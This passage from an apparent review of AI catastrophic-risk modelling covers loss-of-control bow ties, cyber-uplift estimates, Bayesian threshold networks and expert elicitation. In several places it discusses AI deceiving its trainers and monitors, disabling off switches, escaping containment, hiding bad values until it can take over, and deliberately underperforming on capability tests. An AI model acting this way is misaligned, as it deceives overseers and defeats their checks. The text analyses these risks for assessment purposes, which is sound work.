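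The errors in the inputs are probably correlated. The inputs come from a small set of sources, including Carlsmith's report, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a survey of AI researchers and reports by the research organisation RAND and the consultancy Gladstone AI. The modellers acknowledge that they inferred many of the figures because no source stated them. For example, the 60% failure rate for keeping an AI in a sealed environment rests partly on forum accounts of a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

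Some of these sources estimate the chance of the final catastrophe, not the chance of a particular threat or failed barrier. Ord's figure of one in ten for a catastrophe from unaligned AI is among the grounds given for how often alignment techniques fail. The modellers then note that their result agrees with expert estimates, including the survey they had used for inputs. This agreement is weak confirmation. (How experts' differing opinions become probabilities is a subject in itself.)

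The model treats the barriers as independent, which is hard to believe for deception. An AI that could fool the people training it to accept correction might well fool those monitoring it too. If the failures of the three barriers to deception overlapped as much as their individual probabilities allow, the probability of that path would rise from 2.7% to 9%. Making the same change for every threat would bring the total to roughly a third. The modellers warn that correlated failures could make the risk higher than their estimate.

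Dependence between the threats, by contrast, can inflate the model's estimate of the total risk. The model adds the six paths as if no two could occur together, but an AI that deceives its developers to gain power might also disable its off switch. Adding those paths counts one loss of control several times.

The right side of the model has six consequences, from the collapse of infrastructure to human extinction, with barriers of their own. The modellers calculate an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. They present this as the severity once people have already lost control, and take it to mean that the barriers would prevent most of the harm. But their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the score would be about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the six consequences together. The low score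 is therefore not evidence that people could limit the damage.

Carlucci and colleagues declined to put numbers on loss of control. They point out that there is no agreed way to break it down into steps and no mature test of whether a model is inclined to resist control. The bow tie is still useful as a set of assumptions that others can change. Anyone who thinks alignment techniques fail 80% of the time can enter that figure and see how the result changes.

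### Harm that accumulates

These models all end in a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can get into vital networks through insecure household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust the authorities enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

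An analyst could still put "unrecoverable collapse" at the top of a fault tree, but the branches below it would be difficult to draw. Trust and economic stability are matters of degree, and harms reinforce each other in loops that a standard fault tree cannot show. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance.

A fixed tree could miss most of the risk of collapse if society becomes more fragile over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a major shock, and that 1% of such shocks would cause a collapse. The risk of collapse over 20 years is then about 2%. If the share of shocks causing a collapse instead rises by one percentage point a year, from 1% to 20%, the risk is about 19%. An analyst who used only the first year's figures would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly ten, even with a perfect estimate of how often shocks occur. Preventing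 one particular cyberattack would also not help much, since a different shock could have the same effect.

One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread, but not that it would be permanent, since those economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real but argues that ignoring it would be worse, and proposes monitoring each sector for warning signs and simulating how the harms interact. The paper includes neither simulations of this kind nor probabilities, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that accumulating harms are harder to model mathematically.

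Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to handle both kinds of risk by describing each risk along seven dimensions before mapping its pathway. Chin covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The table compares the two forms of loss of control.

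| Dimension | What it describes | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds or fails at what it does | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people or AI cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several are responsible | One | Several |
| Linearity | Whether there are feedback loops and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
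| Reach | Whether harm spreads to people outside the activity | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct or a secondary effect | Direct | Variable |

The labels can help an assessor choose a method. Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and STPA for non-linear ones. That advice would have favoured adding a second method to the 2026 bow tie for gradual loss of control. However, assigning the labels takes judgement. Chin's summary of the six risks labels gradual loss of control "competent" and "first-order", but the detailed discussion uses "variable" in place of both labels. Chin also describes the harm from biological weapons as internalised, although most of the victims would have had no part in making or using the weapons.

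Chin describes each pathway as a sequence of hazard, event and consequence. In the gradual case, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. This pathway includes a slow harm that ASI-PATH leaves out, but it still runs in one direction, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. Chin's label for the risk reflects the feedback loops that make it non-linear, but the pathway omits them.

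The sequence fits two of the other risks poorly. Chin finds no single trigger for environmental damage, because emissions build up continuously. Chin also says that almost any event could trigger a war between countries already racing to develop AI.

The pathways are more informative about where to intervene. For sudden loss of control, Chin places most of the measures early, such as halting development when AI comes close to automating AI research. For the gradual form, early measures are difficult because people want the capabilities that create the hazard, so most measures come later and involve managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their basic needs. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities and draws only one scenario for each risk, so the pathways cannot show which of these measures would prevent more harm.

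## Estimating the probability and size of a specific harm

Chin's pathways have no probabilities, and many of those in the 2026 bow tie had to be inferred. Numbers are easier to support for a narrower harm that existed before AI, such as the money companies lose each year to one kind of cyberattack.

Two research groups have proposed detailed methods for this. One method estimates the expected loss from a particular scenario, and the other estimates the probability that AI has pushed a risk past a limit.

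### Six steps from a scenario to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three things: how often a chain of events begins, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of an attempt, and the harm from a successful one.
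3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how an AI model with a given score would change each estimate. The change is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

A scenario consists of a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues suggest categories for cybersecurity that give 560 combinations. They narrow these down by dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and prioritising those that have been common in the past or in which AI seems likely to help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but think new ones will make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

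Here is an invented example for one scenario over a year:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 9% |
| Loss from each success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss | $2 million | $5.4 million |

AI adds $3.4 million to the expected loss, making it 2.7 times as large. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in the year rises from 64% to 94%.

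The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. Suppose an attempt has three stages, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 without AI, which gives a 5% chance of success overall. If AI raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the overall chance becomes 9%. No stage's probability has risen by more than a quarter, but the whole attempt is 1.8 times as likely to succeed. Each probability must be conditional on success at the stages before it, as in the event tree for the pressure tank.

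The best number of stages is not obvious. Narrow stages are easier to match with a particular test, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert asked whether an attacker will get in at all can draw on everything they know about break-ins, including routes nobody has written down. If the analyst instead estimates from a list of routes, the estimate leaves out any route missing from the list. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a stage when there are good data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

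When a stage has several routes through it, the calculation depends on whether an attacker can try them all. Suppose one route works 30% of the time and another 20%, independently of each other. An attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time. An attacker who has to commit to one, and picks each equally often, succeeds 25% of the time. Analysts often add a small "leak" probability for routes they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which biases their estimates downward.

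The baseline relies on past incident rates, case studies and specialist review. In a small test of the review, a cybersecurity expert examined 12 probabilities, three of which had been deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to notice than unintentional ones.

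### From a test score to a probability

A benchmark score does not measure how many companies will be attacked, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to relate benchmark tasks to attackers' chances of success. They order a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI model for which this is the hardest task it can reliably do, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate the probability that attackers with that model would succeed at a certain stage of an attack.

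Suppose the experts' answers for one stage are 25%, 27%, 30%, 38% and 50%. The analyst joins these points to make a curve. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst finds the hardest task the model can do and reads the probability off the curve, without asking the experts again. The curve also covers future models whose abilities fall within the benchmark's range.

Other evidence, such as uplift studies that compare how well people do a task with and without AI, might be better than benchmarks. But uplift studies are expensive, and each applies only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them on every new model. They look for benchmarks that the best models are still far from completing, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them.

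The ordering of tasks is a weak point, because the order of difficulty can differ between people and AI models, and from one model to another. A model may solve the fourth task and fail the second, and the analyst then has to decide where to place the model on the curve. Each estimate also relies on a single benchmark, even when the stage requires several skills.

### What a range on each input does to the result

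For each input, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The analyst turns these answers into a probability curve.

Murray and colleagues represent probabilities with the Beta distribution, which only covers values from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). With α = 9 and β = 91, the mean is 9%, and about 90% of the probability lies between 5% and 14%.

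For quantities such as dollars, they use a stretched version called the PERT distribution, for which

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a successful attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $9 million, the mean cost is $3 million. The expected loss with AI is then $8.1 million. Multiplying the best guesses gave $5.4 million, which is a third lower.

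In each round of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves and calculates the loss. The losses from many rounds form a distribution. Drawing all the values in a round from one expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, which the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument did not do.

To see how uncertainty builds up, suppose that each input in the example with AI has a 90% range:

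| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 9% | 13.5% |
| Loss from each success | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The expected loss is $1.2 million with every input at its low value and $24.3 million with every input at its high value. If the inputs vary independently, 90% of the results fall between about $2.2 million and $13.3 million. This calculation uses lognormal curves, on which half the central value is as likely as double. If the inputs always rise and fall together, the 90% range is $1.2 million to $24.3 million. The high value of the most uncertain input is four times its low value. The top of the 90% range for the loss is about six times the bottom if the inputs are independent, and about 20 times if they move together.

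The relative increase in expected loss due to AI can be more certain than the expected loss with or without AI. If a successful attack does the same damage in both cases, the damage cancels out of the ratio, so the expected loss is 2.7 times as large with AI even if nobody knows how much damage an attack would do.

These ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not how much individual attacks vary. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $101 million. The average is $2 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks might put it at $1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

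### Nine models of cyber risk

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured all harm in dollars and took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques.

The team considered two dozen benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that the AI model has to find, exploit or repair. The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. At the lower level, attackers have the best AI of October 2025, which could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. At the higher level, they have AI that can reliably do every task in both.

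With the AI of 2025, the expected loss exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. With AI that could do every task, the expected losses were higher still. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the explanation offered is that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The rest is a side effect of the method. Language models simulating experts made most of the estimates, and their ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline for one input is the range above, from $1 million to $9 million with a mean of $3 million, a simulated expert might raise the most likely value from $2 million to $2.2 million but give a range of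 only $1 million to $3.4 million. The mean would then fall to $2.2 million, even though the expert thought AI would make a typical attack slightly more damaging. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI reduces these risks.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, their contributions can be compared using the logarithms of their increases. In the invented example, attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.8, so attempts account for 41% of the uplift and the chance of success for 59%. In the nine models, the main contribution came from more attackers, a higher chance of success or greater damage, depending on the scenario, but never from more attempts by each attacker. A defence aimed at only one of these factors would therefore do little in some scenarios.

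Nine human experts assessed one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Their estimates implied a much larger increase than those of the simulated experts, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results for the other eight scenarios come from simulated experts alone, so they could be far too low if the same gap exists there. (Whether the humans or the language models were closer to the truth is a separate question.)

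The uncertainty grew with the AI's ability in almost every scenario. The four factors contributed about equally to it, so better data on any one of them would not narrow the result much. In the human experts' results for ransomware, a few very large losses pulled the mean above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions and considers comparisons between scenarios more useful.

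The choice of benchmarks is probably a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI model can deceive people, yet the largest increase with the AI of 2025 was in phishing, which depends on deception. The estimators had to guess how well a model could deceive from its ability to solve technical problems. A member of the project, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, says that the reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation and that some experts thought the tasks they saw had little to do with the stage they were estimating. The team is adding other evidence, including incident reports and more realistic tests. A critic in the same discussion suspects that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than modelling it.

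The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities and that defenders do not respond. If safeguards blocked attackers' use of the AI half of the time, the $3.4 million of uplift in the invented example would fall to $1.7 million. Better defences could reduce it further. The results are therefore closer to an estimate of what AI could add without safeguards or better defences than to a forecast.

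*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a separate study by the research organisation GovAI, estimates in dollars how much AI could increase the harm from one type of attack. It breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. In 2025, GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if advanced AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers do work that only elite ones could do before. If that ability were widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was only a pilot, but its question specified what attackers could do, so respondents did not have to infer this from a test score.

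### A network that estimates whether a limit has been passed

To decide whether to stop, a developer needs a limit on tolerable risk as well as an estimate of expected loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts with the limit. It objects that companies' existing thresholds mostly treat a model as dangerous above a certain level of ability and safe below it, and proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

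Each node in the network is a variable with several possible states, and arrows run from causes to effects. A node with no arrows leading into it has a prior, which is a starting probability for each of its states. Every other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states.

Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing that includes the quality of AI-written messages, the strength of email filters and whether an employee opens a malicious message. The figures here are invented:

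| Quality of messages | Email filter | Chance that an employee opens one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong | 2% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |
| Expert | Strong | 10% |
| Expert | Weak | 30% |

If there is a 40% chance that attackers' AI writes at expert level, and 70% of companies have strong filters, weighting the four rows by these figures gives a 9% chance that an employee opens a message.

Now a developer tests the AI. Assume that a model that writes at expert level passes the test 90% of the time, and a weaker one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

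P(expert given a pass) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The network carries this new probability, called the posterior, along the arrows, which raises the chance that an employee opens a message from 9% to 13%. The analyst did not have to treat the test as proof that the AI writes at expert level.

The calculation also works backwards. If the analyst learns only that an employee has opened a malicious message, the probability that an expert-level AI wrote it rises from 40% to 71%. The analyst can also estimate the effect of a change, such as giving every company a strong filter, which would lower the chance that an employee opens a message from 9% to about 5%.

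An analyst can enter an expert's opinion into the network as if it were a small set of data, and the weight given to that opinion can affect the estimate as much as trial results do. Suppose an expert thinks that a filter misses 10% of malicious messages, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, or two misses in 20. If the filter then misses nine messages in a trial of 30, the combined estimate is 11 in 50, or 22%. If the analyst had given the opinion the weight of 200 observations, the estimate would be 29 in 230, or about 13%.

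In a full network, the final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Someone has to define these states before the network can show how likely each one is. Jackson and colleagues use a sample threshold that AI passes if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, or causes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds.

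They have so far built only small illustrative networks, but their review of phishing shows what kind of evidence a real one could use. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Such a result could help fill in a table like the one above. Other evidence is harder to use. About four times as many phishing attacks were recorded in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

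### Loops and large tables

Arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but attackers and companies respond to each other. When attackers write better messages, companies improve their filters, and attackers then change their messages again. In a single diagram, the quality of the messages and the filters would each depend on the other, so the calculation would have no node to start from.

The analyst can get round this by giving each variable a separate node for each month. January's messages then affect February's filters, which affect March's messages, and no arrow leads backwards. But a network with ten variables needs 120 nodes to cover a year, along with estimates of how quickly each side responds. The analyst could instead simulate attackers and defenders as individual agents, which also requires assumptions about how they behave.

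Tables also grow quickly. The six yes-or-no causes mentioned earlier give 64 combinations. If each cause has four states, there are 4,096, and no panel of experts could estimate that many probabilities carefully.

A formula called a noisy OR gate makes the task manageable. The analyst estimates one number for each cause, namely the chance that it would produce the effect by itself. If those causes that are present have chances p₁, p₂ and so on, then

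P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Six yes-or-no causes then require six numbers instead of 64. But the formula treats the causes as working independently, so it cannot represent two abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Such combinations are one of the main reasons for modelling the whole risk instead of testing abilities one by one.

### Choosing between the two methods

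The methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Murray and colleagues also connect their estimates in a Bayesian network, and use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through it. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because simulation typically needs historical data. The nine cyber models show that expert estimates can replace such data, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate.

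| | Scenario method | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm should we expect from this kind of attack? | How likely is it that the risk has passed a limit? |
| Main result | A distribution of annual losses | A probability for each level of risk |
| Defences | Fixed in the nine cyber models | Nodes in the network |
| New evidence | A new test score moves the estimate along the curve | Any evidence linked to a node changes the probabilities |
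| Progress so far | Nine models with estimates | Small illustrative networks |

A company deciding whether to spend money on staff training or better filters could use the scenario method to compare the losses each would prevent. A regulator who wants to know when to step in would find a network built around the limit more useful. In a later review based on an expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues conclude that the field will probably need several models, because a single model designed to answer both questions could distort the answers. Each method could also supply inputs to the other. For example, the annual loss from a scenario could be a node in a threshold network.

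The scenario method is more useful for now because it produces actual numbers that critics can dispute. The threshold network handles defences and mixed evidence better in theory, but nobody has yet shown that experts can fill in a large one for AI.

### Inputs that move together

Both methods become harder to use as the number of inputs grows, because any two inputs may be related. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current risk models assume that the inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

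The nine cyber models deal with some of this. Every estimate depends on one of two test scores, so a more capable AI model raises many of them at once. But the models leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose each successful attack causes a $2 million loss, and 20 attempts with a 5% chance of success are as likely as 40 attempts with a 13% chance. The averages are still 30 attempts and 9%, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of $5.4 million. The correct expected loss is $6.2 million, because the larger number of attempts comes with the higher chance of success.

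A misleading test score would distort the estimate more. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, an analyst might use the lower figure for all three stages in the earlier example and estimate a 5% chance of success instead of 9%. Murray and colleagues expect that the possibility of such errors, if included, would outweigh every other input.

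Adding a correlation for each of the 45 pairs of inputs would not necessarily improve the estimate, because the correlations would also be guesses. A model with fewer inputs may be more accurate. If several inputs clearly share a cause, such as the attacker's skill or an error in testing, the analyst can add that cause as a single node instead of estimating every pair.

### How quickly the inputs go out of date

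In May 2024, GPT-4o could do 12.5% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark. By October 2025, the best score was 55%. The curves that link scores to probabilities are meant to stay usable as models improve, since the analyst only has to read off the probability at the new score. But the curves end at the benchmark's hardest task, so a model that can only just complete every task gets the same score as a much stronger one.

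Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI model tries to break into, resemble real attacks more closely than puzzles do. Jackson and colleagues describe a welcome move towards such tests, including those run by the UK AI Security Institute. But the test results can also go out of date. If one AI model never manages to take over a test network and the next model does so in every run, an analyst who relied on the first model's results would have used a success rate of zero when the next model's rate was 100%.

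Neither figure would be the chance that a real attack succeeds. If nobody was defending the test network, for example, the analyst would still have to estimate how much difference a defender would make. After a jump like that, the analyst would also need to check any curve based on older models.

Falling costs could also undermine one finding from the nine cyber models. The simulated experts did not expect AI to greatly increase the number of attempts each attacker makes, because attackers risk being caught and lack infrastructure. If an attempt cost only $200 in computing time, the 30 attempts in the invented example would cost $6,000. The other obstacles would remain, but money would no longer stop many attackers from trying again.

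The baselines in the cyber models use data from roughly the previous two or three years, when few attackers relied on AI. As more attackers adopt it, new data on attacks without AI will become scarce, and analysts will have to compare current attacks with increasingly old ones.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not just on fixed dates. Reasons for an update include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. The analyst has to record the assumption behind each number. Otherwise, someone who learned that a new AI model had beaten a test network would not know which estimates to change.

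## Asking experts, forecasters and language models for probabilities

The analyst of the pressure tank could look up how often relays stick, but nobody has a record of how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so an analyst who wants a probability has to rely on estimates. Published estimates range from well under 1% to more than 90%. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from asking different questions, choosing different people and combining their answers in different ways. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks such guesses may be the best evidence available, though analysts could also ask experts for something other than a probability.

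### Running a Delphi study

Researchers use a Delphi study to gather estimates from a group without letting its most senior or talkative members set the answer. Murray and colleagues ran one for their model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They followed a version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom accepted.
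2. Each expert worked alone from the baseline figures and descriptions of the test tasks. For every question, the expert gave an estimate, a range and the reasons for them.
3. The experts met online to discuss one another's estimates. Superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion.
4. Each expert worked alone again and gave a second, final set of estimates.
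5. The researchers combined the final estimates.

In a traditional Delphi study, participants never meet. Talking clears up misunderstandings faster but brings back some of the social pressure that anonymity removes. The private second round is meant to limit that pressure.

Collecting estimates from experts in this way takes weeks or months. The ransomware model had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To shorten the process, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

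Some answers were still odd. One expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some of the outliers were about as confident as the people in the middle. The outliers weren't necessarily wrong, since the group's average could be far from the truth.

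### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Three common ways to combine these into one figure are the arithmetic mean (their sum divided by five), the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) and the median (the middle answer). The last two columns of the table show what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

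| Method | Result | If the lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | If the highest answer rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.2% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.68% | 0.27% | 0.79% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is more than ten times the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, but it depends mostly on the highest answer, 30%, which makes up more than four fifths of the total. The geometric mean makes sense if everyone is trying to estimate the same number and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It is sensitive to very small answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. One person can't easily manipulate the median, but it stays at 1% however high the answers above it are.

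Averaging experts' ranges raises a similar problem. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 25% to 45%, averaging the ends gives 13% to 24%, which neither expert considers plausible. The simulation by Murray and colleagues avoids this because each round uses only one expert's answers. Half of the rounds would then give a value near 2% and half a value near 35%, so a reader could see that the experts disagreed.

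### Finding where two experts disagree

Combining experts' probabilities into one figure hides why they disagree. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) traced a dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to three of the six conditions in ASI-PATH, the fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe. They chose probabilities to represent each thinker's published arguments. They also chose how much weight to give Bostrom's position on each condition, with the rest going to Goertzel's.

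| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Probabilities (Bostrom, Goertzel) | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | An AI could hide bad values until it is strong enough to take over | An AI would reveal bad values before it learned to deceive people | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | Human values are extremely hard to instil | They are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.3 |
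| The AI does not make its own goals safe | An AI will protect whatever goals it has | Superintelligent minds may converge on the same values | 0.95, 0.5 | 0.9 |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Bostrom's positions then give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 51%, and Goertzel's give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. With the weights in the table, the result is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%.

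On a logarithmic scale, about half of the fivefold gap comes from disagreement over whether people can give an AI safe goals, 39% from whether it would correct its own goals, and 11% from containment. If these figures are roughly right, research on how well AI learns human values would do more to settle the dispute than research on how early an AI could deceive people.

Bostrom's view of containment received a low weight partly because AI in 2017 was nowhere near outwitting people. That reason is weaker now, because by 2025 Anthropic had published tests in which chatbots resorted to deception in fictional scenarios, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Goertzel could reply that the researchers caught the deception, as he would expect. But even raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 only moves the total from 25% to 29%.

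The model can also show a trade-off between containing an AI and giving it safe goals. Bostrom favours isolating an AI project from the world, while Goertzel thinks contact with people would help an AI learn good values. If isolation halved the chance that containment fails, the total would fall from 25% to 13%. But if isolation also raised the chance of unsafe goals from 55% to 90%, the total would go back up to 21%.

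Baum and colleagues made these estimates with little effort, as an illustration, and say that the 25% is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The model assumes that someone will build self-improving AI, which is not certain, and both thinkers could be wrong. The weighting also combines their estimates separately for each condition, as if an expert could agree with Bostrom on one and Goertzel on the next. With equal weights, this gives 26%, while averaging the two thinkers' totals gives 31%.

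### What panels of experts estimate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays particular attention to such risks. Among experts on all the risks, not only AI, 42% had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

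*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about that risk. They estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics.

Its current figures come from a larger panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* how they chose 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere to make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe. Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an AI-related catastrophe must kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the same threshold as in the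 2022 tournament. The experts also answered for two hypothetical scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the medians, and its last row gives figures from AIRO, an automated forecast.

| Who, and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
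| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress makes the risk more than 12 times as high by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts do. Their median probability that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

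*What Amodei's 25% refers to.* The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the panel's figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Axios report it links to does not support this. An interviewer asked Amodei for a "p(doom)", which Axios explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei objected to the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without defining "badly" or giving a date. He put the remaining 75% on things going really, really well, so he assigned no probability to outcomes in between.

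Someone could accept both that 25% and the panel's 2%, because the two estimates define a bad outcome differently. For example, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two more of today's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Many people would say that things had gone very badly if that happened, even if nobody had died. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction itself at 10% to 20%, well above the panel's estimate for a much less severe outcome.

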